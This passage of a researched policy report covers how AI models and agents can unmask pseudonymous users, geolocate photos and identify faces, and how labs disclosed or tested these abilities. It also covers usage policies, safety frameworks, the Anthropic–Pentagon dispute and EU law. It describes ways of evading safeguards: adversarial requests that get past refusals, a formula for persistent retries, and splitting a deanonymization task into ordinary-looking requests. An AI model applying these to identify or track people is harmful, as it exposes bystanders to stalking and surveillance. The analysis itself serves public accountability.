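| People | Named correctly | Named wrongly | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 338 Hacker News users | 226 | 25 | 67% | 90% |
| 25 academics on Reddit | 13 | 5 | 52% | 72% |
| 36 Reddit users discussing careers | 9 | 1 | 25% | 90% |
| 33 scientists in published interviews | 9 | 2 | 27% | 82% |

Everyone in the first three groups had already revealed who they were. Editing their profiles removed the identifiers, but the remaining text was still written by people who didn't mind being found. A careful whistleblower wouldn't have mentioned the colleagues and cafes. Results from the career group suggest how much such details matter. Once the obvious identifiers were gone, many of those users' comments contained only general talk about software, and recall dropped to 25 percent. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the Hacker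 News profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts, so 67 percent is a poor estimate of the ordinary user's risk.

The scientists are the only people in the table whose identities someone else had tried to protect. The AI company Anthropic had interviewed 125 of them about how they use AI and published partly redacted transcripts. The researchers had the agent try to identify the 33 who had talked about their past research, and judged its answers by hand because no answer key exists. They counted refusals together with failures to find anyone, 22 in all, so the result doesn't show how many scientists the model could have named if it had never refused.

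### Matching accounts in bulk

An agent on the open web is hard to study because its results depend partly on the search engine. The researchers therefore built a second system that matches accounts within a fixed pool. It resembles face recognition. A model summarizes each account, software converts the summary into a list of numbers, and a search finds the accounts with the most similar numbers. A stronger model then reads the shortlist, picks the most likely match and gives a confidence score. The attacker ignores answers that score below a chosen threshold.

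In one experiment, researchers searched for the people behind 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News users. With the threshold set for 99 percent precision, the system found 45.1 percent of them. Without the model that reads the shortlist, it found 4.4 percent, and an adapted version of the Netflix attack found 0.1 percent.

The 45.1 percent recall figure depends on only four or five wrong answers out of roughly 450, so one or two more errors could move the threshold a long way. The paper's separate analysis of pool sizes gives 33.0 percent for the same pool and precision. The two analyses nearly agree at 90 percent precision, with recall of 54.2 and 55.2 percent. As with a face gallery, a larger pool made the task harder, but not by much. Recall at 90 percent precision fell from 68.3 percent with 1,000 candidates to 55.2 percent with 89,000.

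The Netflix method was at a disadvantage there because its inventors designed it for film ratings, not for the 332 professional attributes it had to work with. In a second, fairer experiment, the researchers took 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films in both a large forum and at least one smaller one, and tried to match each person's two sets of opinions. Both methods used the same titles, ratings and dates. At 99 percent precision, the new system found 2.8 percent of the users and the Netflix method found none. At 90 percent precision, the new system found 3.1 percent of those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

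In a third experiment, the team split the histories of 5,000 Reddit users into two halves a year apart and placed the later halves among 10,000 candidates. The system matched a third of the users' halves at 99 percent precision. A person's old and new comments on the same site are probably more alike than their posts on a main account and on a secret account kept for a different purpose.

Everyone the system looked for in these experiments was somewhere in the pool. In practice many people have no second account, and any match the system offers for them is wrong. Lermen and colleagues express this as

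precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of targets who have a match, T is the share of those whom the system finds, M is the share of those it matches to the wrong account, and F is the share of people without a match for whom it offers one anyway. Suppose T is 50 percent and both M and F are 1 percent. If everybody has a match, precision is 98 percent. If one person in a hundred does, precision falls to 33 percent, and two of every three accusations are false.

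An attacker can raise the threshold to compensate. The paper reports that a version of the system would still find about 9 percent of matchable users at 90 percent precision if only one target in 10,000 had a match. The experiment was too small to establish this. With matches that rare, 90 percent precision would require the system to offer a match for no more than about one in a million people who have none, and the researchers tested it on only 5,000 such people.

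### Invented interviews with real people behind them

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, used fictional interviews so that they would know who each interviewee was supposed to be. They chose 822 people who had answered the public's questions on Reddit under their own identity, gathered facts from the web pages those people had linked to, and had a model write a conversation with each of them about using AI at work. Reviewers removed the direct identifiers. Thirty human judges tried to tell these interviews from real ones and were right 49.3 percent of the time, no better than chance.

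The five best of fifteen model set-ups named about 48 percent of the interviewees. Two of the five were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a company monitoring their use. For the six strongest set-ups with web search, 89 to 97 percent of their high-confidence names were correct, so an attacker could filter the guesses by confidence and discard most of the wrong ones without checking them.

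The same researchers also tried to identify the people in all 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had released, which cover office workers and artists as well as scientists, and could verify 43 matches, or 3.4 percent. This is lower than 48 percent partly because they used a smaller model on the real interviews and counted only matches that survived several rounds of checking. But much of the gap is probably due to differences between the people, since someone who takes questions from strangers on Reddit and links to a personal website has a richer public record than most employees. The lower figure is a better guide to an ordinary worker's risk, though stronger models would probably raise it.

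Every model that Wen and Li tested both with and without web search did better with it. Three open-weight models still named 15 to 28 percent of the interviewees without search, using information from their training data. With search, the hard part was finding a page that named the right person. When such a page appeared in the results, the models identified the person 91 percent of the time.

Common protections were only partly effective. In a sample of 143 interviews whose subjects at least one model had identified, at least one model could still identify 85.3 percent of the subjects after standard software masked the names of people, places and organizations. Instructing the models to respect privacy worked better, cutting average accuracy from 75.1 to 21.6 percent. But in 37 percent of the cases where a model then withheld the name, its searches had already found it. Anyone running an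 open-weight model can also leave the instruction out.

### Where a photograph was taken

In 2023, Tan, Cao and colleagues tested how well GPT-4V, OpenAI's version of GPT-4 that could interpret images, could locate a few photographs (*On the Promises and Challenges of Multimodal Foundation Models*). It placed Chicago's Cloud Gate sculpture to within 100 meters and a tannery in Fez, Morocco, to within two kilometers. It used prayer flags to identify the Everest region but couldn't tell which side of the mountain it was looking at, and it could narrow a snowy Swiss forest only to the Northern Hemisphere. Because the researchers picked the photographs by hand, the test shows little more than roughly city-level ability where there were buildings to recognize.

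Later teams used larger collections. *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o on Google Street View images. *GeoAgent* (2026) let models move through street scenes and look around before guessing the location. *Not Where You Think* (2026) used a purpose-built method to extract locations from two commercial models. *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on photos from Flickr. The table gives the median error, meaning that half of the guesses were closer to the true location than this distance.

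| Model | Test published | Photographs | Median error | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | February 2025 | Street View | 216 km | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | August 2026 | Street scenes it could explore | 5 km | – |
| GPT-5 mini | October 2026 | Privacy test set | 29 km | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | October 2026 | Privacy test set | 9 km | 26% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | November 2026 | Flickr | – | 17% |
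| Gemini 3.8 Flash | November 2026 | Flickr | – | 24% |

The fall from hundreds of kilometers to fewer than ten is too large to dismiss, but the rows don't form a clean trend because the results depend heavily on the choice of pictures. GPT-4o named the right city for only 12 percent of the Street View images. *AI Sees Your Location, But With A Bias Toward The Wealthy World* (2025) tested GPT-4o and another model on 90 city pictures and found accuracies of 79 to 85 percent. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that 25 models did poorly on generic street images but reached 61 percent accuracy on images resembling social media posts. The higher accuracy on social media-style images is worse for privacy because stalkers look at social media.

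A model with a low median error can also make some very large errors. In *Not Where You Think*, Gemini 3 Flash had an average error of 521 kilometers, although half its guesses were within about 9 kilometers. A guess that close can identify a town but not a house. A guess within one kilometer is more dangerous, particularly to someone whose pursuer already knows the town.

Whether the models now outperform people depends on how skilled the people are. In *GeoAgent* the human reference had a median error of 996 kilometers. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) compared models with champions of GeoGuessr, a game in which players work out where a street scene is. The best champion named the right country 97 percent of the time, compared with 88 to 91 percent for GPT-5 and three Gemini models. In September 2026 Anthropic described its own models as approaching "superhuman capabilities"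 with outdoor photos. Postma and Ramalho (2026) tested this claim for the investigative outlet Bellingcat in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?* and concluded that the models had improved greatly but that humans remained key.

Jiang and colleagues also compared general models with tools that researchers had built for locating photos. On the usual Flickr test, a specialized tool called GeoRanker came first, placing 33 percent of the pictures within a kilometer. But GeoRanker looks up similar pictures in a database, which contained some of the test pictures and many others by the same photographers. When the team removed those photographers' work from the database, GeoRanker's score fell to 12 percent. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol, which don't use the database, then took the first two places. GeoRanker's method might still work against someone who has posted hundreds of pictures with their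 locations attached. For tracking anyone else, a general-purpose model was the better tool, although its developers had trained it to do many other things.

Small open models can also identify where a photo was taken. The Decoder's *GeoVista brings open source AI geolocation to near parity* reports that one such model named the right city for 73 percent of one set of images, compared with 79 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Cawley (2026), in *This AI tool can now turn ordinary household photos into location clues*, described a tool that works from pictures taken at home, not just on the street.

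### Smart glasses joined to a face search engine

The Harvard project that added face recognition to Meta's glasses shows how someone can assemble a surveillance system from parts sold for other purposes. AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio revealed it a few days after Meta's September 2024 product event, according to WBUR's *Dox Glasses* (2025). They streamed video from the glasses to Instagram, and a computer program scanned the stream for faces to look up (Biometric Update, *PimEyes says Meta glasses integration could have ‘irreversible consequences’*).

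A face search engine returns web pages, so the students used a large language model to link the information scattered across different sources. Notebookcheck calls this step the core of the system. The system could find addresses, phone numbers and part of a person's Social Security number, according to Engadget's *Students used Meta's smart glasses to automatically dox strangers via Instagram streams*.

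Meta and PimEyes, one of the search engines the students used, both played down their part. According to Ars Technica, Meta noted that any photograph of a person carries the same risks, and PimEyes said that it only points to pages where a picture appears and doesn't identify anyone. Each statement fairly describes one component but not the assembled system, for which no company was responsible.

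The students wanted to expose a privacy problem, not to sell a product. Their video of successful identifications is good evidence that the parts work together, but it can't show how often the software failed or named the wrong person. PimEyes banned the students' accounts, which shows one point where a company could intervene. There are fewer such points when someone matches anonymous posts to a name. Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies can block this, since an attacker can divide the work into summaries, searches and rankings that look like ordinary requests.

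### Newsrooms, rescue work and misuse

People worked out where photographs were taken, for good reasons, long before AI. Talreja and colleagues recount that Frederick Cook offered a summit picture as proof that he had climbed Denali in 1906, and that later investigators discredited him partly by showing that it was taken on a different mountain. Journalists now do the same with images from wars and disasters. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* describes 500 trials that Bellingcat ran in June 2025. One ChatGPT model did best, but Google Lens, an ordinary image search tool, beat most of the other models.

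Models are more useful for suggesting where to start an investigation than for verifying a picture. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos* found that when models got a photo's location wrong, they often had trouble with the date and photographer too. Talreja and colleagues found that even when models named the right country, they gave much weaker reasons than human experts and sometimes cited details that weren't in the picture. These weaknesses limit honest users more than dishonest ones, because a journalist has to publish evidence that readers can check, while a stalker can go to a plausible address without it.

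Tan and colleagues also describe earlier work in which language models picked out exact locations from messages posted during disasters, which could help emergency services reach the senders. Relatives looking for a missing person may have only old posts and a last photograph, which these systems can analyze. But none of these tests measured success in missing-person cases, and the Reddit results suggest that someone who had written little online would be hard to find. A false match would waste searchers' time and might lead strangers to the wrong person's door.

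The harmful uses are just as poorly measured. Lermen and colleagues warn of governments unmasking dissidents, companies linking forum posts to customer records, and criminals tailoring scams. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* (2026) includes its own demonstration of photo location and lists risks that include tracking and threats to women. These fears are reasonable, but neither source counts how often people have misused the models. Reporters learned how police used Flock's cameras because officers had to log their searches and public records laws made the logs available, but nobody keeps such a log when a person runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

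## What AI labs disclosed and withheld at launch

OpenAI tried GPT-4V, its image-reading model, with blind people before releasing it to the general public, the same order that Meta's memo later proposed for NameTag. But before the wide release, OpenAI trained GPT-4V to refuse to name people in photographs, and it published its reasons.

OpenAI began a trial of GPT-4V in March 2023 with Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers. The app's new tool, Be My AI, used the model to describe users' photographs. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tested it until early August. By September, 16,000 testers were requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day.

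Jonathan Mosen, a blind chief executive in New Zealand, used the app to work out which dispensers in a hotel bathroom held shampoo, conditioner and shower gel, according to Deccan Herald's *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces*, a syndicated New York Times story from July 2023. Then the app stopped describing faces and showed a message that it had obscured them for privacy reasons. Mosen was disappointed because he felt he should get the same information as a sighted person.

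Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, told the Times that the model could name mainly public figures, such as people with a Wikipedia page. It recognized OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but not his employees. She said this was not unexpected, because the model had learned from images and text on the internet. In effect, the training data served as a small gallery of famous people, though nobody had assembled it for that purpose.

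OpenAI had several reasons to withhold the ability. Illinois and Europe require consent to use biometric data. The model might also comment on a person's gender or mood, or invent a name for someone who was almost famous.

Microsoft and Google were just as cautious with their chatbots. The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition* reported that Bing Chat blurred faces and Bard deleted any picture of a person. But Google's image search tool, Lens, identified Altman from a photograph, and Bing Chat suggested ways to look up the person whose face it had just blurred.

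### Describing a face and naming its owner

The blurring went further than many blind users thought privacy required. Be My Eyes called the missing descriptions "frustrating and disappointing" in *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023). It stressed that it was not asking for identification, which raised legal issues that would take longer to resolve. Its users wanted to check their own appearance and to know what the people in family photos looked like.

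The app's blocking of pictures of people looked arbitrary to users. On AppleVis (2023), a forum for blind users of Apple products, one man reported that after he turned off his Wi-Fi and changed a setting, the app described two pictures of people but still blocked the others. Another AppleVis discussion shows that the descriptions had come back for a while and then disappeared again.

A model can describe a face from the picture alone, but to name the person it must also link the face to a record outside the picture. If an app tells a blind man that the woman opposite him has gray hair and red glasses, he still doesn't know who she is, but with her name he could look up her employer and perhaps her address.

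The two tasks can overlap, since a detailed description helps someone who already has a few candidates in mind. A user could also give the model a stranger's photograph and a photograph labeled with a name, and ask whether they show the same person. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-4V to refuse that comparison as well. This closed the loophole, but it also prevented the model from recognizing friends a user had enrolled, which Microsoft's Seeing AI does.

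OpenAI wrote in the system card that it was designing a way for Be My Eyes to describe faces without naming anyone. It hoped to "someday" let blind people identify others, if it could address privacy and bias. It also asked whether blind people should receive special consideration.

Blind people have since begun to use AI models to describe their own faces. *Blind users can use AI models as virtual mirrors* mentions a man who felt insecure after a model described his hair color and expression differently from how he understood them. Psychologists worry about the effect on people who can't check such judgments. That risk falls on the person who asked for the description, whereas naming a stranger puts a bystander at risk.

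### What the 2023 system card disclosed

OpenAI tested whether GPT-4V could identify people in photos of celebrities, members of Congress and employees, who represented less public people. At launch, the model refused more than 98 percent of requests to identify someone, and its rate of correct identifications fell to zero. The GPT-4V system card also charts how well the model could tell people apart, so readers could see some of the capability as well as the safeguard.

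OpenAI discussed location more briefly but candidly. It acknowledged that the model could help find people who didn't want others to know where they were, and reported that in most cases the model could not identify a location more precisely than the city. Tan and colleagues got much the same result in a small test that year.

Besides the blind testers, more than a thousand developers and other early users tried the model over three months. OpenAI analyzed a sample of their requests from July and August and found that a fifth were general questions about an image, such as "what", "where" or "who is this?" People were therefore asking for names before the public launch, although the card doesn't give a separate figure for those requests.

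GPT-4V is a counterexample to the pattern in Meta's memo. Its use widened from blind people to everyone, but this was not function creep by Koops's definition, because OpenAI had announced in March that GPT-4 could accept images, and the trial's stated purpose was testing before a general release.

OpenAI gave up fairly little by limiting face recognition in GPT-4V. The model was much worse at recognizing faces than Clearview or PimEyes, and most people wanted it for other things. The limit came from training and policy, which OpenAI could later change. Still, OpenAI accepted a real loss for the blind users whose needs made the launch look sympathetic, and it told the public what it had withheld.

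### Voices

OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, could hold a spoken conversation. A model that understands speech may also recognize who is speaking, and the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) named surveillance as a potential risk. OpenAI trained the model to refuse to identify people by their voices. It could still name a speaker who had been introduced in the recording, or attribute a famous quotation. For example, if a stranger read the opening of the Gettysburg Address, the model should credit Abraham Lincoln.

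In OpenAI's tests, an early version of the model correctly refused 83 percent of voice-identification requests, and the launch version correctly refused 98 percent. The model also became better at answering permitted requests, but still got only 83 percent of those right. The errors may include refusals to say who wrote a famous line. If OpenAI had published only the refusal rate, the safeguard would have appeared to have almost no downside.

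In its account of speaker identification, OpenAI gave no figure for how accurately GPT-4o could recognize voices without the refusals. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the safeguard blocked a weak capability, and so prevented little, or a strong one that would have been a powerful tool for anyone who got around the refusals.

### Photo location in image-reasoning models

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, released in April 2025, could crop and enlarge parts of a picture while reasoning about it, then search the web for what they found. OpenAI presented them as models with strong visual perception, suited to difficult math, coding and science. Users quickly tried them on holiday photographs. heise's *ChatGPT can now localize image locations much more precisely* noted that OpenAI's launch announcement about image reasoning didn't explicitly mention finding locations.

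OpenAI's (2025) system card for o3 and o4-mini reports tests of whether the models would name a person in a picture. Both scored 100 percent on ordinary requests. On adversarial requests, written to get around the refusals, o3 scored 95 percent and o4-mini 88 percent, compared with 77 percent for the older o1. The card's section on safety tests includes no tests of identifying where a photograph was taken. OpenAI had published such a test in 2023, when its model could usually identify only a city, but left it out of this section when o3 and o4-mini were attracting attention for doing better.

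When the news site TechCrunch asked about privacy, OpenAI replied that visual reasoning made ChatGPT more helpful in "accessibility, research, or identifying locations in emergency response". It also said that it trained the models to refuse requests for private information and monitored for abuse. PetaPixel's *When AI Can Geolocate a Photo* (2025) quoted the statement and objected that it didn't directly address the problem. The objection is largely fair, because a rule against naming people in pictures doesn't stop the model from locating someone whose photo shows only the view from her new apartment.

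The statement is an example of benign framing after launch, in response to criticism. It doesn't show that OpenAI hid the capability on purpose. The company may have seen locating photos as one of the many things a better vision model could do. That reasonably describes how such models develop, but it is a poor basis for deciding what bystanders need to know.

The scores on adversarial requests also look less reassuring if a user can keep trying. Suppose each attempt has an independent probability r of meeting a refusal. The chance of getting past it at least once in n attempts is

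1 − rⁿ

If r is 95 percent, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 40 percent, and if r is 88 percent, it is 72 percent. Real attempts are not independent, because a trick that fails once will often fail again. A model that stops refusing may also give the wrong name, and a company can suspend a user who keeps asking. But a score for single requests can't measure how well the safeguard would work against a persistent stalker.

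### People search in research and browsing agents

In February 2025 OpenAI launched deep research, an agent that searches the web over many steps and writes a report with citations. OpenAI suggested it for finance, science, policy and engineering. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) clearly explained that the agent could combine a person's addresses, relatives, interests and past activities, which may each reveal little, into an "unexpectedly comprehensive view" of their life.

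OpenAI trained the agent to refuse requests for information such as a private person's home address, even if it was already online. It also added a blocklist and monitored for abuse. It then tested the agent with and without these safeguards:

| Test prompts | With safeguards | Without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 55 written by people | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| 200 generated by a model | 0.98 | 0.78 |

The scores measure how well the agent followed OpenAI's rules on personal data, and 1.0 is perfect. The comparison shows how much the safeguards contributed. But 0.96 on 55 prompts corresponds to about two failures, and with so few prompts the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 88 to 99 percent. The test also covers only what OpenAI's rules forbid.

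The same card also reports results on PersonQA, which asks a model for publicly available facts about people. OpenAI uses it to measure how often models make things up. Deep research answered 86 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 50 percent for GPT-4o. OpenAI rightly presented this as progress on accuracy, but a model that makes fewer mistakes about people is also better at investigating them. The test starts from a known person, so it doesn't measure the ability to unmask an anonymous account, which Lermen and colleagues later studied.

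OpenAI gave Pro subscribers access to deep research before it published the system card. A petition, *Demand for Immediate Release of OpenAI's Deep Research System Card*, objected that OpenAI had promised the card only when it widened access to subscribers on its cheaper Plus plan. OpenAI wrote in the card that it had tested deep research before the Pro launch and used the time before the wider release for further checks. A small first release can be a sensible precaution, but it protects only the users who are still waiting for access, and the people whom Pro subscribers looked up were exposed from the first day.

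ChatGPT agent, released that July, combined deep research with a browser that could click and type. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the agent should not search for or infer personal data "over which people have high expectations of privacy". The agent correctly refused 98.5 percent of privacy-invasive tasks. On a harder set of conversations about personal data, modeled on real use, 93.2 percent of its responses were safe. The outside experts OpenAI recruited to attack the agent focused on biological risks and on malicious instructions hidden in web pages.

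The agent's card also introduced a set of image tests covering hate, extremism, illicit activity, attack planning, self-harm and erotic content, but not naming people. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) used the same set in its vision section. OpenAI may still test face identification and train its models to refuse it. But that section doesn't disclose how often Astra would name a stranger in a photograph, which OpenAI did disclose in 2023 for a much weaker model.

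The next table compares the launches. Each company test used different prompts, so a higher percentage doesn't mean a safer model.

| System | Use shown at launch | Identification risk in the card | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | Describing images | Naming faces, locating photos | Over 98% refused |
| GPT-4o | Spoken conversation | Naming speakers | 98% correctly refused |
| Deep research | Research reports | Assembling personal information | 96% and 98% within the rules |
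| o3 and o4-mini | Math, coding, image analysis | Naming faces | 95% and 88% on adversarial requests |
| ChatGPT agent | Research and online tasks | Researching private data | 98.5% refused |

### Usage policies

A model's refusal stops the user immediately, while a company has to notice violations of its usage policy and then act on them. But a policy can forbid purposes that aren't apparent from a single request, such as building a database.

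A late-2025 version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* prohibited customers from building face recognition databases without consent and from identifying people in public in real time by their faces or bodies. It also barred them from monitoring or profiling people's private information without authorization. A copy kept by the policy tracker ConductAtlas also includes bans on social scoring and on predicting crime from someone's personal traits alone.

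Some of these rules resemble European law. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's Prohibited Practices Requirements* tells customers that the Act bans untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or security cameras and restricts live biometric identification by law enforcement. OpenAI's own ban on live identification was broader because it applied to every customer, not just police.

The rule for intelligence agencies was looser. OpenAI prohibited use for "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval", so it could approve such a use privately. Outsiders could tell from the policy that exceptions were possible, but not whether OpenAI had made any.

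Anthropic has also changed how it words its restrictions. An older version of its policy prohibited businesses from using its products for face recognition, covert tracking, battlefield management or predictive policing. In its *Usage Policy Update*, the company wrote that it had simplified its language on law enforcement without changing what it allowed, and that it still restricted surveillance, tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring. Under Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, customers may not use agents to track people's movements or online activities without notice or consent.

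These public rules may not apply to every customer. According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, Anthropic reserves the right to tailor the restrictions in government contracts. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also mentions adjusted safeguards for approved users in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

The restrictions on a model also depend on which company sells it. Microsoft offers OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud service under its own terms. Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition* reports that an earlier version of those terms prohibited all users from identifying people by their faces. In 2024 Microsoft banned US police from using the service for any face recognition. It barred police elsewhere from live identification on mobile cameras but may have left them other options.

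### Surveillance and the frontier safety frameworks

A usage policy lists what customers may not do. A frontier safety framework commits the developer to measure certain dangerous capabilities and to take precautions, or delay a release, if a model exceeds a threshold. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework.

In February 2025 OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk in every category was medium or lower after safeguards. By April the second version of the framework tracked biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, according to OpenAI. Neither version tracked surveillance. OpenAI tested deep research for privacy problems, but no score on those tests would have triggered the framework's limits.

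Tracking can make a large difference to how a lab handles a model. When OpenAI determined that GPT-6 Astra might reach the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity, it encrypted copies of the model, restricted its use even among staff and monitored everything it did with tools. OpenAI also paused internal work that didn't comply.

Surveillance should be tracked in the same way partly because its harms can be severe and hard to undo. Once a government has identified an anonymous dissident, it can't make the name secret again. The agent that Lermen and colleagues tested cost only a few dollars per person. Researchers have also shown they can measure the capability. A formal threshold would require developers to measure how well a model can identify people without its safeguards, information that several of OpenAI's cards leave out.

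The main argument against covering surveillance in a framework for severe harm is that such a framework can't include everything. Finding people relies on everyday skills, so a threshold low enough to cover it might restrict every useful model. Much of the harm also depends on the customer and on local law, which usage policies can address more directly. And if open-weight models can already do the work, withholding one company's product may protect few people.

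These objections are weaker for identification in bulk. An ordinary user may have a good reason to look for one person, but hardly anyone needs to match thousands of anonymous accounts with real names. Cybersecurity is also dual-use, yet OpenAI set a threshold for it. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the list, which shows that the categories are a matter of judgment and that a company can add them as well as remove them.

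### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A government agency that wants to use a model for surveillance has far more bargaining power than an ordinary customer. Anthropic faced this in early 2026, in a contract dispute with the US Department of Defense over its model Claude. TechRadar's *Pentagon may sever Anthropic relationship over AI safeguards* put the amount at stake at $200 million.

Relations between Anthropic and the Pentagon had been tense since January, when the US military captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the military had used Claude in the operation. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had not discussed specific operations with the Pentagon. The talks concerned Anthropic's "hard limits around fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance". The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, without further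 limits set by the company.

On February 27 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security, a label that can make it harder for a company to sell to the federal government. According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* (2026), the Pentagon did so after Anthropic refused to remove the two limits.

A serious argument supports the government's position. Elected officials and courts already decide what surveillance is lawful, and a supplier that can veto particular uses takes some of that decision away from them. The military also has reason to worry about depending on a product whose maker might object in the middle of an operation.

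One argument for a limit is that new technology can make surveillance more intrusive without any change in the law. Naarttijärvi found that Swedish rules on call records stayed the same while the records came to reveal far more. Similarly, rules written when analysts had to read files one at a time may permit much more intrusive surveillance once a model can read millions. A company that knows what its model can do may notice this before legislators act. But the public evidence doesn't show that the Pentagon planned to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. A buyer may reject a restriction on principle or to avoid arguments over what it covers.

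Courts reached different conclusions about two parallel designations the government had made under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found one to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

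The appeals court's reasoning creates a problem for any lab that wants to enforce a usage limit. Enforcement requires some continuing control over the model, such as training it to refuse certain tasks or cutting off a customer who breaks the terms. The government treated that kind of control as the danger. A lab that gave up this control could keep the limit in its contract but could do little to make the customer comply.

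Anthropic kept its limits when the Pentagon demanded their removal, and it suffered consequences for refusing. The limits may not have prevented any surveillance, because they apply only to users of Anthropic's models. An unnamed adviser to the Trump administration told Axios that one of the Pentagon's other AI suppliers had already agreed to full use of its model, and that two more were showing flexibility.

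## What capability disclosure and staged release could require

OpenAI decided for itself which identification risks to test and report. Legislators have written binding rules for some surveillance products, but many of those rules depend on the purpose that the company itself states.

### Laws that depend on the stated purpose

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organizations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process it later in a way incompatible with those purposes (as quoted by the Carter Center). Lawyers call this purpose limitation. *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013), by the Article 29 Working Party, a group of the EU's data protection authorities, says the principle inhibits "mission creep", which is close to what Koops calls function creep.

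Using data for a new purpose isn't automatically unlawful. The Working Party advised weighing how the new purpose relates to the old one, what people could reasonably have expected, how sensitive the data is, how the new use would affect them, and what safeguards are in place. The GDPR now has a compatibility test in Article 6(4), which Thomas Helbing's *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)* explains. A doorbell company might pass if it reused stored clips to improve its motion detector, but it would probably fail if it searched them for one visitor's face. The test doesn't apply when a national law authorizes the new use, so it wouldn't necessarily stop a request like the one Singapore's police made for contact-tracing data.

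Purpose limitation also protects only data already collected. A company that announces a wider purpose and then starts collecting new images must justify collecting them, but it hasn't broken an earlier promise.

The EU is revising the GDPR. The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They want to keep the current definition of personal data, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The existing rules apply until the negotiations produce a new law.

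Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 ties consent to a purpose. Before a private company scans someone's face, it must tell them in writing what the scan is for and how long it will keep the data, and it must get a written release. People can sue for $1,000 or more per violation. Ring can't get a written release from a courier who walks up to a doorbell, which helps explain why it doesn't offer its face alerts in Illinois. But the law doesn't apply to an AI agent that identifies someone from their forum posts, because the agent doesn't scan their face.

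### Intended purpose in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, as specified in the instructions, the technical documentation and "promotional or sales materials and statements" (European Commission, *Article 3*). An advertisement can therefore have legal consequences. If Ring had advertised Search Party in Europe as a way to find people, a regulator could have used the commercial as evidence of that purpose. A company that advertises only the sympathetic use gives regulators less evidence that it intends any other.

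Providers of general-purpose systems have even more room to avoid a high-risk classification. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* cites Dessislava Savova, a partner at the law firm Clifford Chance, who says such a provider could argue that it had not designed its system for a particular high-risk use. The argument would fail if the provider's documents referred to that use. On this reading, a lab has a legal reason to leave surveillance out of its system card.

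The Act also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", or use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behavior. White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) objects that this definition doesn't explain whose intention counts. The Act's definition of intended purpose seems to answer the objection by naming the provider, but it also lets the provider set the baseline for judging misuse.

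Two of the Act's bans concern face recognition. One prohibits AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or security cameras. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series of legal analyses, explains that a database counts if it can be used for face recognition, even if that isn't its only purpose. The ban doesn't cover collecting pictures of specific people or scraping voices, and it seems to allow police to keep using existing databases. Italy, France and the Netherlands had already fined Clearview a total of €70 million under the GDPR, and the Italian regulator found, among other things, that the company had breached purpose limitation.

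The other ban stops police from using live face recognition in public places unless it is strictly necessary for one of a few objectives. One of these, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, is "the search for missing persons". Delhi's police cited the search for missing children as their authority for face recognition, and within two years they were using it to screen a political rally. The European exception is narrower, since each use normally needs advance approval from a court or independent authority, and suspects must be wanted for offenses that can carry at least four years in prison, according to the European Commission's *Recital 33*. Scholars writing in Verfassungsblog still consider the exceptions vague.

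As the Future of Privacy Forum stresses, the ban applies only when a system is remote, live, in a public space and used for law enforcement. So it doesn't cover a homeowner's doorbell or a search of saved footage.

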